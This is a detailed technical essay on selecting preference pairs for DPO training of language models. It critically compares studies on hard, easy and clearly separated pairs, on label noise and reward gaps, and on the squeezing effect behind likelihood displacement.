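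Suppose that 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and that a trained DPO model ranks the better response higher in 80% of pairs, whether or not the label is correct. A pair has a negative margin when the model's ranking contradicts the label. This happens in the 16% of pairs that are correctly labelled but misranked by the model (0.8 × 0.2) and the 16% that are wrongly labelled but correctly ranked (0.2 × 0.8), so half of the pairs with negative margins are labelling errors. If the model is right in 90% of pairs, the figures become 8% and 18%, and labelling errors make up more than two-thirds of the pairs with negative margins. Using a more accurate model to select hard pairs by their negative margins therefore yields a higher proportion of wrong labels.

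If people would be evenly divided between two responses, neither label is wrong, but DPO still widens the margin in favour of whichever response was chosen in the single recorded judgement. Swapping the labels of many such ties would change nothing on average.

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explained why difficult pairs harmed their models. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, and the harm remained. They concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

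The test could have missed errors in a sizeable minority of the labels, and any number of ties, because swapping every label in a group creates more errors than it corrects unless over half of the labels were wrong. Another limitation is that the team ran it on a small dataset known for its quality. Their finding that larger models could use more of the difficult pairs is better evidence that many of these pairs were correctly labelled.

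A developer can tell the three cases apart by having the same pair judged several more times. If most judges support the label and the model still ranks the pair wrongly, the pair is hard. If most judges contradict the label, the label is wrong, and if they split evenly, the pair is a tie. Judging every pair several times is expensive, but a developer can limit this to pairs with low margins. Qu and colleagues instead used a stronger model, and kept a passage as a negative only if that model gave it a relevance score below 0.1. In a manual check, more than 90% of the labels selected by such thresholds were right.

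### The argument from the gradient

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, describe emphasising hard examples as a widely used principle. One of their examples is a version of DPO for recommender systems that gives more weight to rejected items the model still scores highly. Qi and colleagues justify the principle for DPO with an argument about the gradient, similar to one that Xiong and colleagues had made for retrieval:

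1. The loss gives a pair more weight when its implicit margin is lower.
2. Hard pairs have low margins.
3. Hard pairs therefore produce larger gradients.
4. Larger gradients teach the model more.

The loss gives hard pairs more weight, as Rafailov and colleagues intended, but not at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. The margins that Qi and colleagues use to select pairs come from other models, so a pair with a margin of −2 in their ranking and a pair with a margin of 5 begin with equal weight in the new policy. As training continues, the easy pairs reach high margins and lose influence, so standard DPO comes to favour hard pairs without any selection. Removing the easy pairs in advance saves computation, but the weighting alone is not evidence that it also produces a better model.

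Hard pairs are certain to have low implicit margins only if hardness is defined by that margin. The loss gives a pair no extra weight just because the policy is very likely to write the rejected response. In an earlier example, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 15 nats higher than the chosen one's. Training has to open a log-ratio gap of 15 nats before the chosen response becomes the more likely of the two. At a beta of 0.1, that gap gives a margin of 1.5, which lowers the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.18. If the reference model's difference is 50 nats, with the same beta, the weight falls below 0.01 before the chosen response becomes more likely.

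*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* describes a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that was trained for five epochs on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. When its loss on unseen pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs in which the rejected response had started out more likely. Training mostly increased the margins of pairs already in the right order.

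The argument also assumes that no margin is negative. Under that assumption, Qi and colleagues show that the weight is greatest at a margin of zero, but the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. Their selection rule sorts pairs by the signed margin, so it first takes pairs with negative margins, which the assumption excludes. Many of these pairs may be labelling errors.

They also argue that pairs with margins near zero are the most informative because the model's predictions are least certain there. This argument does not support choosing the most negative margins either, since at a margin of −3 the model predicts with high confidence that the label is wrong. *FocalPO* (2025) instead reduces the influence of pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

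The size of a gradient also depends on how much the two responses have in common, because shared effects cancel. The near-copy about the seasons begins with the same eight words as the chosen answer, and the contributions of these words to the gradient cancel exactly. The words after the change are also the same, but their contributions cancel only in part because the text before them differs.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each response has 20 tokens, each token contributes a gradient of length 1, and the gradients of different tokens are at right angles. For two unrelated responses, the difference between their gradients has a length of √40, or about 6.3. In the near-copy, the gradients of eight tokens cancel, one token differs, and the remaining 11 have gradients close to those in the chosen answer (a cosine similarity of 0.9). The difference then has a length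 of √(2 + 11 × 0.2), or about 2. With a margin of zero, the near-copy produces about as large a gradient as an unrelated response that the model already ranks correctly with a margin of 1.6.

A large gradient is not necessarily a useful one. Xiong and colleagues measured larger gradients and faster training with their hard negatives, but their theory is about estimating the average gradient over all examples with less noise. The sampling method it analyses draws examples with large gradients more often, then scales those gradients down to compensate, so the model still learns from the same overall mixture. Keeping only the hardest 10% of pairs changes the mixture, and the theory does not establish whether the new one is better.

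Qu and colleagues' unfiltered negatives are a clear counterexample. The model ranked those passages highly, so by that argument they should have been especially instructive. Adding them made the model much worse, because many of the gradients pushed it away from correct answers. In DPO, the Adam optimiser further weakens the link between gradient size and learning. Its steps are about the same size whether all the pairs in a dataset are hard or all are easy.

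### Choosing the nearest response that is clearly worse

A developer who wants hard negatives but not false ones can choose the rejected response closest to the chosen one, subject to a minimum difference in quality. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this kind in *Beyond the Vacuum* to train a model that advises on rewriting a web page so that AI search tools cite it more. The model picks a combination from 15 strategies, such as adding statistics or making the text more concise.

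For each page, the team tried up to 50 combinations of strategies and measured the page's visibility five times with each. The combination with the highest average became the chosen response if it was significantly better than leaving the page alone. The rejected response had to be significantly worse than the chosen one, with a t-statistic (the difference in averages divided by its standard error) above 1.86. From the combinations that met this threshold, the team took the one that differed from the chosen response in the fewest strategies, and used the smallest t-statistic to break ties. If no combination qualified, they dropped the page.

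The next table applies the rule to four invented candidates. The chosen combination has an average of 30, and every average has a standard error of 1.

| Strategies that differ | Average | t-statistic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.7 | Excluded as a possible tie |
| 2 | 26 | 2.8 | Selected |
| 6 | 27 | 2.1 | Qualifies, but differs more |
| 9 | 18 | 8.5 | Qualifies, but differs most |

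The candidate with an average of 27 is closer in quality to the chosen combination than the selected candidate is, so the rule puts similarity ahead of a small reward gap once the difference is reliable. The rule does not fully protect against ties, because the chosen combination has the best of up to 50 noisy averages. Luck has probably inflated its score, so some combinations that are just as good will appear significantly worse.

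Pairs that contained only the two lists of strategies were of little use. The model's average visibility score was 24.1 after SFT and 23.9 after DPO, which Sourirajan and colleagues attribute to the lack of meaningful difference between the lists. They then had another model write a detailed justification for each list, using the measured scores as a guide, and trained on the justifications as well. With these longer responses, DPO raised the score from 29.3 to 32.6. But because each list had its own justification, the two responses in a pair were no longer similar in wording, even though they still recommended similar strategies.

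## Whether to train on close or clearly separated pairs

Sourirajan and colleagues required the rejected response to be reliably worse than the chosen one, then looked for the most similar candidate. Other researchers have asked how much worse it should be, and their answers conflict. Some measure the distance between the two responses by the reward gap and others by the implicit margin, but the two measures are not interchangeable. When Gao and colleagues sorted preference pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by their loss under held-out DPO models, the reward gaps in the three groups overlapped heavily, whether a reward model or GPT-4 supplied the scores.

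### Seven positions on the reward scale

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, systematically tested the reward gap. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they used both the developer's instruction-tuned version and a base version that they fine-tuned on chat data themselves. Each model wrote 200 responses to every prompt from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them.

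Preference datasets usually pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The team instead calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the 200 scores for each prompt and picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to 1 and 2 SD on either side of it. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so the team built 21 datasets for each model and trained 84 policies in all.

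The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response is 2 SD above the mean.

| Rejected response | Llama Instruct | Llama base | Mistral Instruct | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above the mean | 34.6 | 15.9 | 21.9 | 11.2 |
| At the mean | 47.8 | 18.6 | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| 1 SD below | 47.7 | 18.9 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 SD below | 48.2 | 19.5 | 32.6 | 18.1 |
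| Lowest of 200 | 42.6 | 14.8 | 30.9 | 15.3 |
| (Before DPO) | 23.8 | 7.5 | 17.6 | 6.9 |

All four models did best with the rejected response 2 SD below the mean, and Xiao and colleagues call this position crucial. The numbers support a weaker claim for most of the models, which is that both ends of the range are bad. For Llama Instruct, the score barely changes between the mean and 2 SD below it. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so an uncorrected win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and differences of half a point mean little. The losses at the two ends, 13 and 6 points, are much larger. Mistral Instruct is the exception, since its score climbs steadily as the gap widens and falls by less than 2 points at the minimum. (Its runs also used a beta ten times as high as the others.)

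A repeat with 400 samples per prompt on Llama Instruct gave a similar pattern, with 50.7 when the rejected response was 2 SD below the mean, 46.8 at the mean, 39.4 at the minimum and 35.2 at 1 SD above. Results varied more across the middle of the range this time, which is some evidence for choosing a clearly bad rejected response over an average one.

Two things may explain why a rejected response 1 SD above the mean does so badly. First, if the scores are normally distributed, it scores higher than 84% of what the model writes, so any probability it loses in training may go to average responses instead of better ones. Second, the model may be unable to tell such similar responses apart. When the team paired the highest-scoring response with one 2 SD above the mean, the training loss stopped falling early.

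### Why the worst of 200 is not like the worst of five

The lowest score depends on how many responses the developer samples. On average, one in six of a model's possible responses would score below the worst of five samples, but only one in 201 below the worst of 200. The next table converts this into standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores. It also gives the length-controlled win rates that Xiao and colleagues obtained for Llama Instruct by pairing the best sample with the worst.

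| Samples per prompt | Average position of the worst | Win rate, best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 SD below the mean | 45.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 SD below | 46.9 |
| 60 | 2.32 SD below | 43.0 |
| 200 | 2.75 SD below | 43.1 |
| 400 | 2.97 SD below | 42.0 |

A developer who samples 80 times as many responses therefore ends up with a worse model. The chosen responses don't explain this, because the best of 400 scores higher than the best of five. When the chosen response was kept the same and the rejected response was changed from the worst of 200 to one 2 SD below the mean, the win rate rose from 43.1 to 48.1.

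The sigmoid in the DPO loss receives the implicit margin, which starts at zero whatever the reward gap. In their explanation, the team instead put the reward gap into the sigmoid. This gap keeps growing with the number of samples, and they argue that a large enough value leaves almost no learning signal.

Their training curves are better evidence. Among the six tracked datasets that used the highest-scoring response as chosen, loss fell lowest on the one that used the lowest-scoring response as rejected. The policy had learned to separate those pairs easily, after which they had little influence. A response worse than 99.5% of a model's output is also likely to be an unusual failure, and learning to avoid it may do little for the model's usual answers.

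Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses near 3 and 4 SD below the mean and got win rates of 44.1 and 43.6, close to the 43.1 they got with the lowest-scoring response. They conclude that going beyond 2 SD brings no benefit. But if the scores are normally distributed, 200 samples contain on average only 0.27 responses more than 3 SD below the mean, and 0.006 more than 4 SD below. The response closest to either target is usually the lowest-scoring one, so the three datasets must have been nearly identical. The test is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion, but it suggests that retraining on almost the same pairs can shift the win rate by about a point.

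For practical use, the team recommends taking the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response 2 SD below the mean. It averages much closer to 1 SD below, and under a normal distribution it falls below the 2 SD mark for only 11% of prompts. The rule still works, probably because the rejected response's exact position matters little as long as it isn't at either end of the distribution. Win rates rose for all four models as the number of candidates for the chosen response grew from five to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama Instruct at the last step.

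Whether the extra samples are worthwhile depends on the baseline. With 400 samples and a rejected response 2 SD below the mean, Llama Instruct reached 49.1, compared with 45.2 in the same study's five-sample run. However, the SimPO paper had already reported 48.2 for ordinary DPO on the same model with five samples, and the gain over that result is only 0.9 points.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

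Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected responses from several models, scored them with a large reward model and sorted them into five tiers. They ran DPO three times for each combination of tiers and averaged the results. The table shows the average reward gap between the two tiers and the resulting length-controlled win rate, which was 12.7 before DPO.

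| Chosen | Rejected | Reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected tier moved the win rate by only 2.9 points when the chosen response was always the best one, while changing the chosen tier moved it by 10.7 points when the rejected response was always the worst one. A smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, showed the same pattern, with ranges of 1.7 points for the rejected tier and 5.7 points for the chosen tier.

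These ranges exaggerate the contrast, because a higher-quality chosen response also widens the gap. Two rows of the table have similar gaps and so allow a fairer comparison. Best against low has a gap of 4.0 and a win rate of 34.5, while low against worst has a gap of 3.6 and a win rate of 25.8. The higher quality of the chosen response must account for most of the difference in win rate.

The team also tested the effect of replacing only the rejected responses. In one dataset, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 points. In another, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8 points. When the team instead improved the chosen responses and held the gap roughly constant, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

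Xiao and colleagues also found higher win rates with better chosen responses. In three of their datasets for Llama Instruct, the chosen and rejected responses are exactly 2 SD apart. As the chosen response moves from the mean to 1 SD and then 2 SD above it, the win rate rises from 38.8% to 43.7% and then 47.8%.

If the rejected response matters so little, a developer might pick it at random. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Khaki and colleagues, who found that pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. I would expect this when there are few samples. Out of five, the worst is on average 1.16 SD below the mean, and a random pick from the four other than the best is on average 0.29 SD below. Both are in the range where Llama Instruct's win rate was almost flat.

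Randomly selected responses also do not become more extreme as the number of samples grows. However, about one in six is more than 1 SD above the mean, and Llama Instruct did very badly when all its rejected responses were of that kind. A developer could exclude those responses by picking at random from the lower half, and the picks would still not become more extreme with more samples.

### Whether the two studies conflict

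The choice of rejected response changed one model's win rate by almost 14 points in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but never made a difference of more than 3 points in Pan and colleagues'. This is partly because the two teams tested different ranges of gap. They used different units, but a rough conversion is possible because Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts under a reward model from the same Skywork series that Pan and colleagues used. The standard deviations (SDs) were 3.7 and 5.4. On that scale, the gaps run from about half an SD to about 2 SD in the tier experiment, and from 1 SD to almost 5 SD in the first table of this section.

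The worst tier is the poorest of a handful of responses, so it is not comparable to the worst of 200. The finding that it makes a good rejected response does not contradict the finding that extreme outliers do damage.

The disagreement about small gaps is harder to dismiss. Llama Instruct lost 13 points when its gap shrank from 2 SD to 1 SD, but Tülu lost only 3 points when its gap shrank to about half an SD. A likely reason is that the two experiments got their responses differently. In the seven-position experiment, one model wrote both responses, so a pair with a small gap may differ in little except the reward model's score, part of which is noise. In the tier experiment, different models wrote the responses, and one model may be consistently better than another in ways the trained model can learn, even when their responses have similar scores. Neither team tested this explanation.

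### Learning from responses weaker than the model's own

Pan and colleagues conclude that a model is unlikely to become much better than the chosen responses it trains on. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) limits this conclusion. It started from the same Tülu model, but used pairs whose chosen responses came from small models and whose rejected responses were weaker still. With chosen responses from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, DPO did about as well as it did with the official Tülu 3 preference data, averaging 0.4 points higher over a set of benchmarks. The chosen responses in the official data were much better and came from strong models.

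In another run, the chosen responses came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is worse than Tülu at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on them still raised Tülu's GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points, which imitating a weaker model could hardly do. The gain comes from the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. DPO can move the model further in that direction than the chosen response, as the formula for the ideal policy implies at a low beta.

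The choice of benchmark may partly explain why these results differ. In the tier experiment, raising the chosen responses from the low tier to the best tier added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, but an average of only 2.9 points on four other tests. The gains on those tests were 1.1 points on GSM8K, 0.9 on instruction-following, 3.4 on general knowledge and 6.1 on truthfulness. Weak chosen responses may therefore cause little loss on a broad set of benchmarks but a much larger loss on a chat evaluation.

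### Dropping the hardest pairs

A developer with a fixed set of responses can still choose which pairs to train on. Gao and colleagues propose Selective DPO, which keeps only the pairs with the lowest held-out loss. On UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest half. The table compares the method's AlpacaEval 2 results with those of ordinary DPO on the full dataset.

| Model | Measure | Full data | Easiest half | Gain |
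|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Win rate | 15.5 | 25.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 24.9 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 points is in win rate before correcting for answer length. The length-controlled gains are smaller because Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which the team acknowledges. The team tuned the learning rate for its own method but took the figures for ordinary DPO from the SimPO paper.

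A separate set of runs avoids this imbalance because the researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the selected data, which if anything favours ordinary DPO. Training on the easy pairs still gave better results for all four models tested, on both UltraFeedback and a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

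How many pairs are too hard depends on the model. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the cleaner dataset, from the easiest pair to the hardest, and fitted a curve to each model's win rate during training. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

The pairs were in order of difficulty, so the models were trained on the hard ones only after many updates. Over-optimisation could therefore produce a similar curve, and smaller models are more prone to it, as Rafailov and colleagues found with summaries. But if the number and size of the updates were the main problem, lowering the learning rate should have delayed the decline, and it did not. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help either, which is evidence against the model forgetting what it had learned from easy pairs.

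In the team's examples, the rejected responses in the three easiest pairs are written in a babyish style, full of giggles and stage directions, which any model can learn to avoid. Around the 60% mark of the ranking, the labels are correct but the prompts call for long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. In the three hardest pairs, the chosen response is often the rambling one, and the researchers consider two of the three labels wrong. The hardest pairs therefore include both labelling errors and useful training examples.

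Discarding pairs lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of mathematics problems. Mistral scored 40.7% before DPO, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute part of this fall to formatting, since the model often gave the right answer in conversational form and the automatic marker did not accept it. They also point out that the pairs they removed included many mathematics problems. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's accuracy to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by between 1 and 6 points.

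### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi and colleagues did the opposite and kept only the hardest 10% of pairs. They measured the implicit margins with a Llama 3 model, then trained the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four datasets.

| Dataset | All pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
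| Skywork | 18.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 |

The paper's abstract and introduction stress that training on a tenth of the data can match or beat training on all of it. The introduction says it does better in over 67.5% of cases. That figure appears in the discussion of a different task, training reward models, where the published scores show the hardest tenth ahead in only 11 of 20 comparisons. For DPO, training on a tenth of the data wins seven of eight comparisons when the uncorrected win rates are included, a higher share than the introduction's figure.

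But beating the full dataset is not enough to show that hard pairs are better, because on Skywork a random tenth also beat it, by 1.5 points. The improvement from selecting hard pairs is the difference between the last two columns, about 1 point on each dataset. A single difference of that size could easily be noise. Selecting hard pairs helped on all four datasets, which is more persuasive, although this would happen one time in 16 if the selection made no difference.

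The choice of model for measuring difficulty had a small effect. In a test with reward models, Qi and colleagues selected pairs using three different model families, and accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 75.9%. The method's gains also did not come only from selecting long responses. Selecting the longest tenth of the pairs gave 73.0%, above the 71.9% for a random tenth but well below the result for hard pairs.

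### Requiring two sources to agree

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, combine the two kinds of distance by keeping pairs that are clearly separated according to both an outside reward model and the implicit rewards of small DPO-trained models. On UltraFeedback, they found that the two margins were only weakly correlated. Some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative margin according to the reward model.

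Their method converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, by cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest to lie between 0 and 1. It then combines the probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the sources as independent. For two sources:

P(label is right) = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

If both sources give a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, it is 0.69, the same as for two sources that each give 0.6. A high probability from one source therefore cannot make up for a low one from the other, and a probability of 0 from either excludes the pair.

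Deng and colleagues found that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback pairs scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained on the full dataset. They attribute the gain to label noise. Random errors make preferences look weaker than they are, so a model trained on the noisy labels learns rewards that are too small. Selecting pairs with large margins has the opposite effect, because few of their labels are wrong and the remaining noise tends to exaggerate the preference.

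The two biases therefore act in opposite directions, but they do not necessarily cancel. A dataset of clear pairs also makes it more likely that the margins will grow without limit, so the researchers still call for early stopping or some other restraint.

They also had one strong reward model choose the best and worst of a model's own responses, then scored those responses with a second, equally good reward model. Many of the supposedly clear pairs were ambiguous by the second model's scores. This may be another reason the worst of 200 makes a poor rejected response. The lowest of many scores is low partly because the answer is bad and partly because the reward model happened to underrate it, and the error accounts for a larger share as the number of candidates grows.

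### Comparing the selection rules

One team selects the easiest half of a dataset and another the hardest tenth, and both report that their selection beats the whole dataset. The two selections have no pairs in common if both teams rank the pairs in the same order. The next table lists the differences and the gains on UltraFeedback, the only dataset all three teams used.

| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
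|---|---|---|---|
| What measures difficulty | DPO models trained from the same starting model | A different model, already aligned | Small DPO models and a reward model |
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% | Clearest 10% |
| Length-controlled gain | 6.7 and 12.0 | 0.0 | 3 to 8 (type of win rate not specified) |
| Uncorrected gain | 9.8 and 16.4 | 2.7 | |

The choice of model used to measure difficulty probably does not explain the reversal. Gao and colleagues found that ranking pairs with 3-billion-parameter models also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, though less than the larger model's own ranking did. Deng and colleagues found that the implicit margins of 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models were strongly correlated. These findings, and the results of Qi and colleagues on three model families, suggest that models broadly agree on which pairs are hard.

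The share of data kept matters more. Qi and colleagues came close to a direct test by including a version of Selective DPO among their baselines, but their version kept only 10% of the pairs. By length-controlled win rate, it did no better than training on a random 10% on any of the four datasets, and it was 2.1 points worse on Skywork. Gao and colleagues had themselves found that keeping too few easy pairs gives poor results, because the model then sees only the simplest examples. The comparison is therefore evidence against training on only the easiest pairs, but not against dropping the hardest half.

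Deng and colleagues got good results by training on the most clearly separated tenth of their pairs, which seems to contradict this. However, they ranked pairs using a reward model as well as the implicit margin, so that tenth would contain many pairs that are not the easiest by implicit margin alone.

The experiments also started from different models, which adds to the uncertainty. The Selective DPO models had been fine-tuned only on general chat data, while Tülu had been fine-tuned on a broader mixture of tasks, which may have made it better able to use hard pairs. Comparing win rates across papers cannot resolve this uncertainty because evaluation settings vary too much. For example, the same Tülu model scored 12.7 before DPO in Pan and colleagues' experiments and 2.6 in Qi and colleagues'.

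On UltraFeedback, the evidence favours removing the hardest pairs. The gains from removing them are several times larger than the hardest tenth's advantage of about 1 point over a random tenth. UltraFeedback is also known to have wrong labels, which would be concentrated among the pairs with the lowest margins. The case for removing the hardest pairs is weaker for datasets with more reliable labels and for larger models.

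A smaller dataset can also leave out things that chat scores don't measure. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 83.5% with all the pairs, 61.4% with the hardest tenth and 63.4% with a random tenth. Most of the drop came from discarding 90% of the data, and selecting the hardest pairs did not prevent it.

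## Rejected responses the model would or would not write itself

Xiao and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the model they were about to train, whereas Pan and colleagues mostly used responses from other models. A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained or from its starting checkpoint, and off-policy otherwise. Training against an on-policy response can change the model differently from training against an off-policy one, even if a judge would give both the same score.

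### What lowering a probability changes

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 30% of the time and "Reykjavik" once in a million attempts. Halving the probability of "Sydney" frees 15 percentage points for other answers, while making "Reykjavik" a thousand times rarer frees almost nothing. Yet if each is used as the rejected response, the change to "Reykjavik" lowers the DPO loss more. At a beta of 0.1, it adds 0.69 to the implicit margin, compared with 0.07 for the change to "Sydney".

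Training against "Reykjavik" can still change the model's other answers, because they all depend on the same weights. The model might become less likely to name other European capitals, or even to name Reykjavik when asked about Iceland. If the model never writes the rejected response, training against it can change the model's behaviour only through side effects like these.

DPO improved the Olmo 3 reasoning models at mathematics and programming even though the rejected responses came from a much smaller model. Those responses presumably shared weaknesses with Olmo's own, so learning to avoid them had the useful side effect of reducing the same weaknesses in Olmo's responses.

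Any exact long response has a tiny probability, even when the model is confident of every token, so making it less likely frees almost no probability for other responses, even if the model wrote it. But an on-policy response consists of choices that the model often makes, in contexts that it often reaches. Discouraging one of those choices, such as dropping a minus sign, can change many other answers. An off-policy response may contain an unlikely phrase early on, so that every later token follows a context that the model would hardly ever produce. The average log-probability per token reflects this difference better than the total log-probability.

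### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an unlikely token has a predictable side effect, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the squeezing effect. Ren developed the analysis with Danica Sutherland. It starts from the softmax function, which turns the model's raw score for each token, its logit, into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V))

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In a simplified model where training changes only the final layer, one gradient step that lowers the log-probability of token y changes the logits as follows:

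- the logit of y falls by η × (1 − p_y)
- the logit of every other token i rises by η × p_i

where η is the effective step size. The likeliest of the other tokens gets the largest increase. Raising its logit adds most to the denominator of the softmax, which is an efficient way to make y less probable.

The next table shows a vocabulary of four tokens before and after a single step. The step size of 1 is unrealistically large, to make the changes visible.

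| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 87.7% | 59.5% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 28.0% |
| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees only 0.8 percentage points of probability, but A gains more than 10. The rest comes from B and C, which the update did not target. Pushing down A instead raises all three other tokens.

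Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the average probability that the model gives to a token it samples. When a small training step pushes down token y, another token gains probability only if its own probability is above S − p_y. In this example S is 0.54. Pushing down D sets the threshold at 0.53, so only A gains. Pushing down A makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains.

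Under this rule, squeezing can still occur with on-policy sampling. The model writes B a fifth of the time, but pushing B down still sets a threshold of 0.34, which C and D do not reach. Over many updates, however, the logit changes from on-policy sampling cancel on average. The model samples A 70% of the time, and each time the logit of A falls by 0.3η. In the other 30% of cases it rises by 0.7η. The average change is therefore zero, and the same holds for every token. The changes from off-policy rejected tokens do not cancel in this way, because those tokens do not appear in proportion to the model's probabilities.

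DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which can prevent squeezing. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text and both updates have the same weight, the chosen token's logit rises by η, the rejected token's falls by η, and the changes to all other logits cancel. With B chosen and D rejected, A falls from 70% to 52% and B rises to 41%.

Ren argues that this cancellation mostly disappears over a whole response. Suppose two answers to the question about the seasons begin "Earth's axis" and "Earth is closer". The second token follows the same text in both, so the updates at that point cancel. After that the contexts differ, and no matching push on a chosen token cancels the push on a rejected one.

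To test this, Ren trained a small model that predicts each token from the previous one, with a vocabulary of 16. The chosen and rejected sequences were equally long and made of random tokens. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while training on both made them more concentrated. This shows that paired updates don't cancel over a sequence. It is weaker evidence that squeezing caused all of the concentration, because fitting random preferences can itself concentrate predictions.

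*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* gives a related explanation, attributing the squeezing effect to updates on rejected responses that make errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature. The paper treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. Keeping them separate is clearer, because displacement is the observed fall in the probability of chosen responses and squeezing is one possible cause.

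### Where the lost probability went

Ren looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 preference pairs, from either UltraFeedback or a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. During training, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected ones, rewordings of both, answers to other prompts and random strings of words.

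One experiment ran ten epochs of SFT, then DPO at the same learning rate. Most of the tracked responses lost probability much faster once DPO began. These included random strings of words that resembled neither response in the pair, so the faster drop is unlikely to come from DPO directly pushing down text similar to the rejected response.

Ren then tracked a sequence made by taking, at each position, the model's most likely next token given the preceding part of the chosen response. The sequence may not be grammatical, because each token continues the chosen response rather than the sequence's own earlier tokens. Its probability rose throughout DPO while those of the other tracked responses fell. The same happened when the preceding text was random. The rise shows that the model was becoming more confident in the tokens to which it already gave the highest probability, which may be why some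 heavily trained DPO models keep repeating the same phrase.

These measurements suggest an explanation for likelihood displacement. Training on a pair makes its chosen response much more likely, but the squeezing caused by each of the other pairs' rejected responses makes it slightly less likely. With thousands of pairs, these small decreases can add up to more than the increase. They also grow during training, because the rejected responses become less likely and squeezing is stronger for unlikely responses.

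If that is right, making the rejected responses more probable before DPO should help. Ren tried this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then running DPO as usual. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the resulting model to one that had SFT on only the chosen responses before DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
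| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

SFT on the rejected responses made the model slightly worse at first, as expected, but better after DPO. Other responses also lost probability more slowly. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because without it there would be little reason to expect training on rejected responses to help. The size of the benefit is less certain. The two judges' results differ by 13 points after two epochs, and the modified SFT stage used twice as many responses. The experiment also ran DPO for several epochs, more than many developers use, so squeezing may be milder in a typical run.

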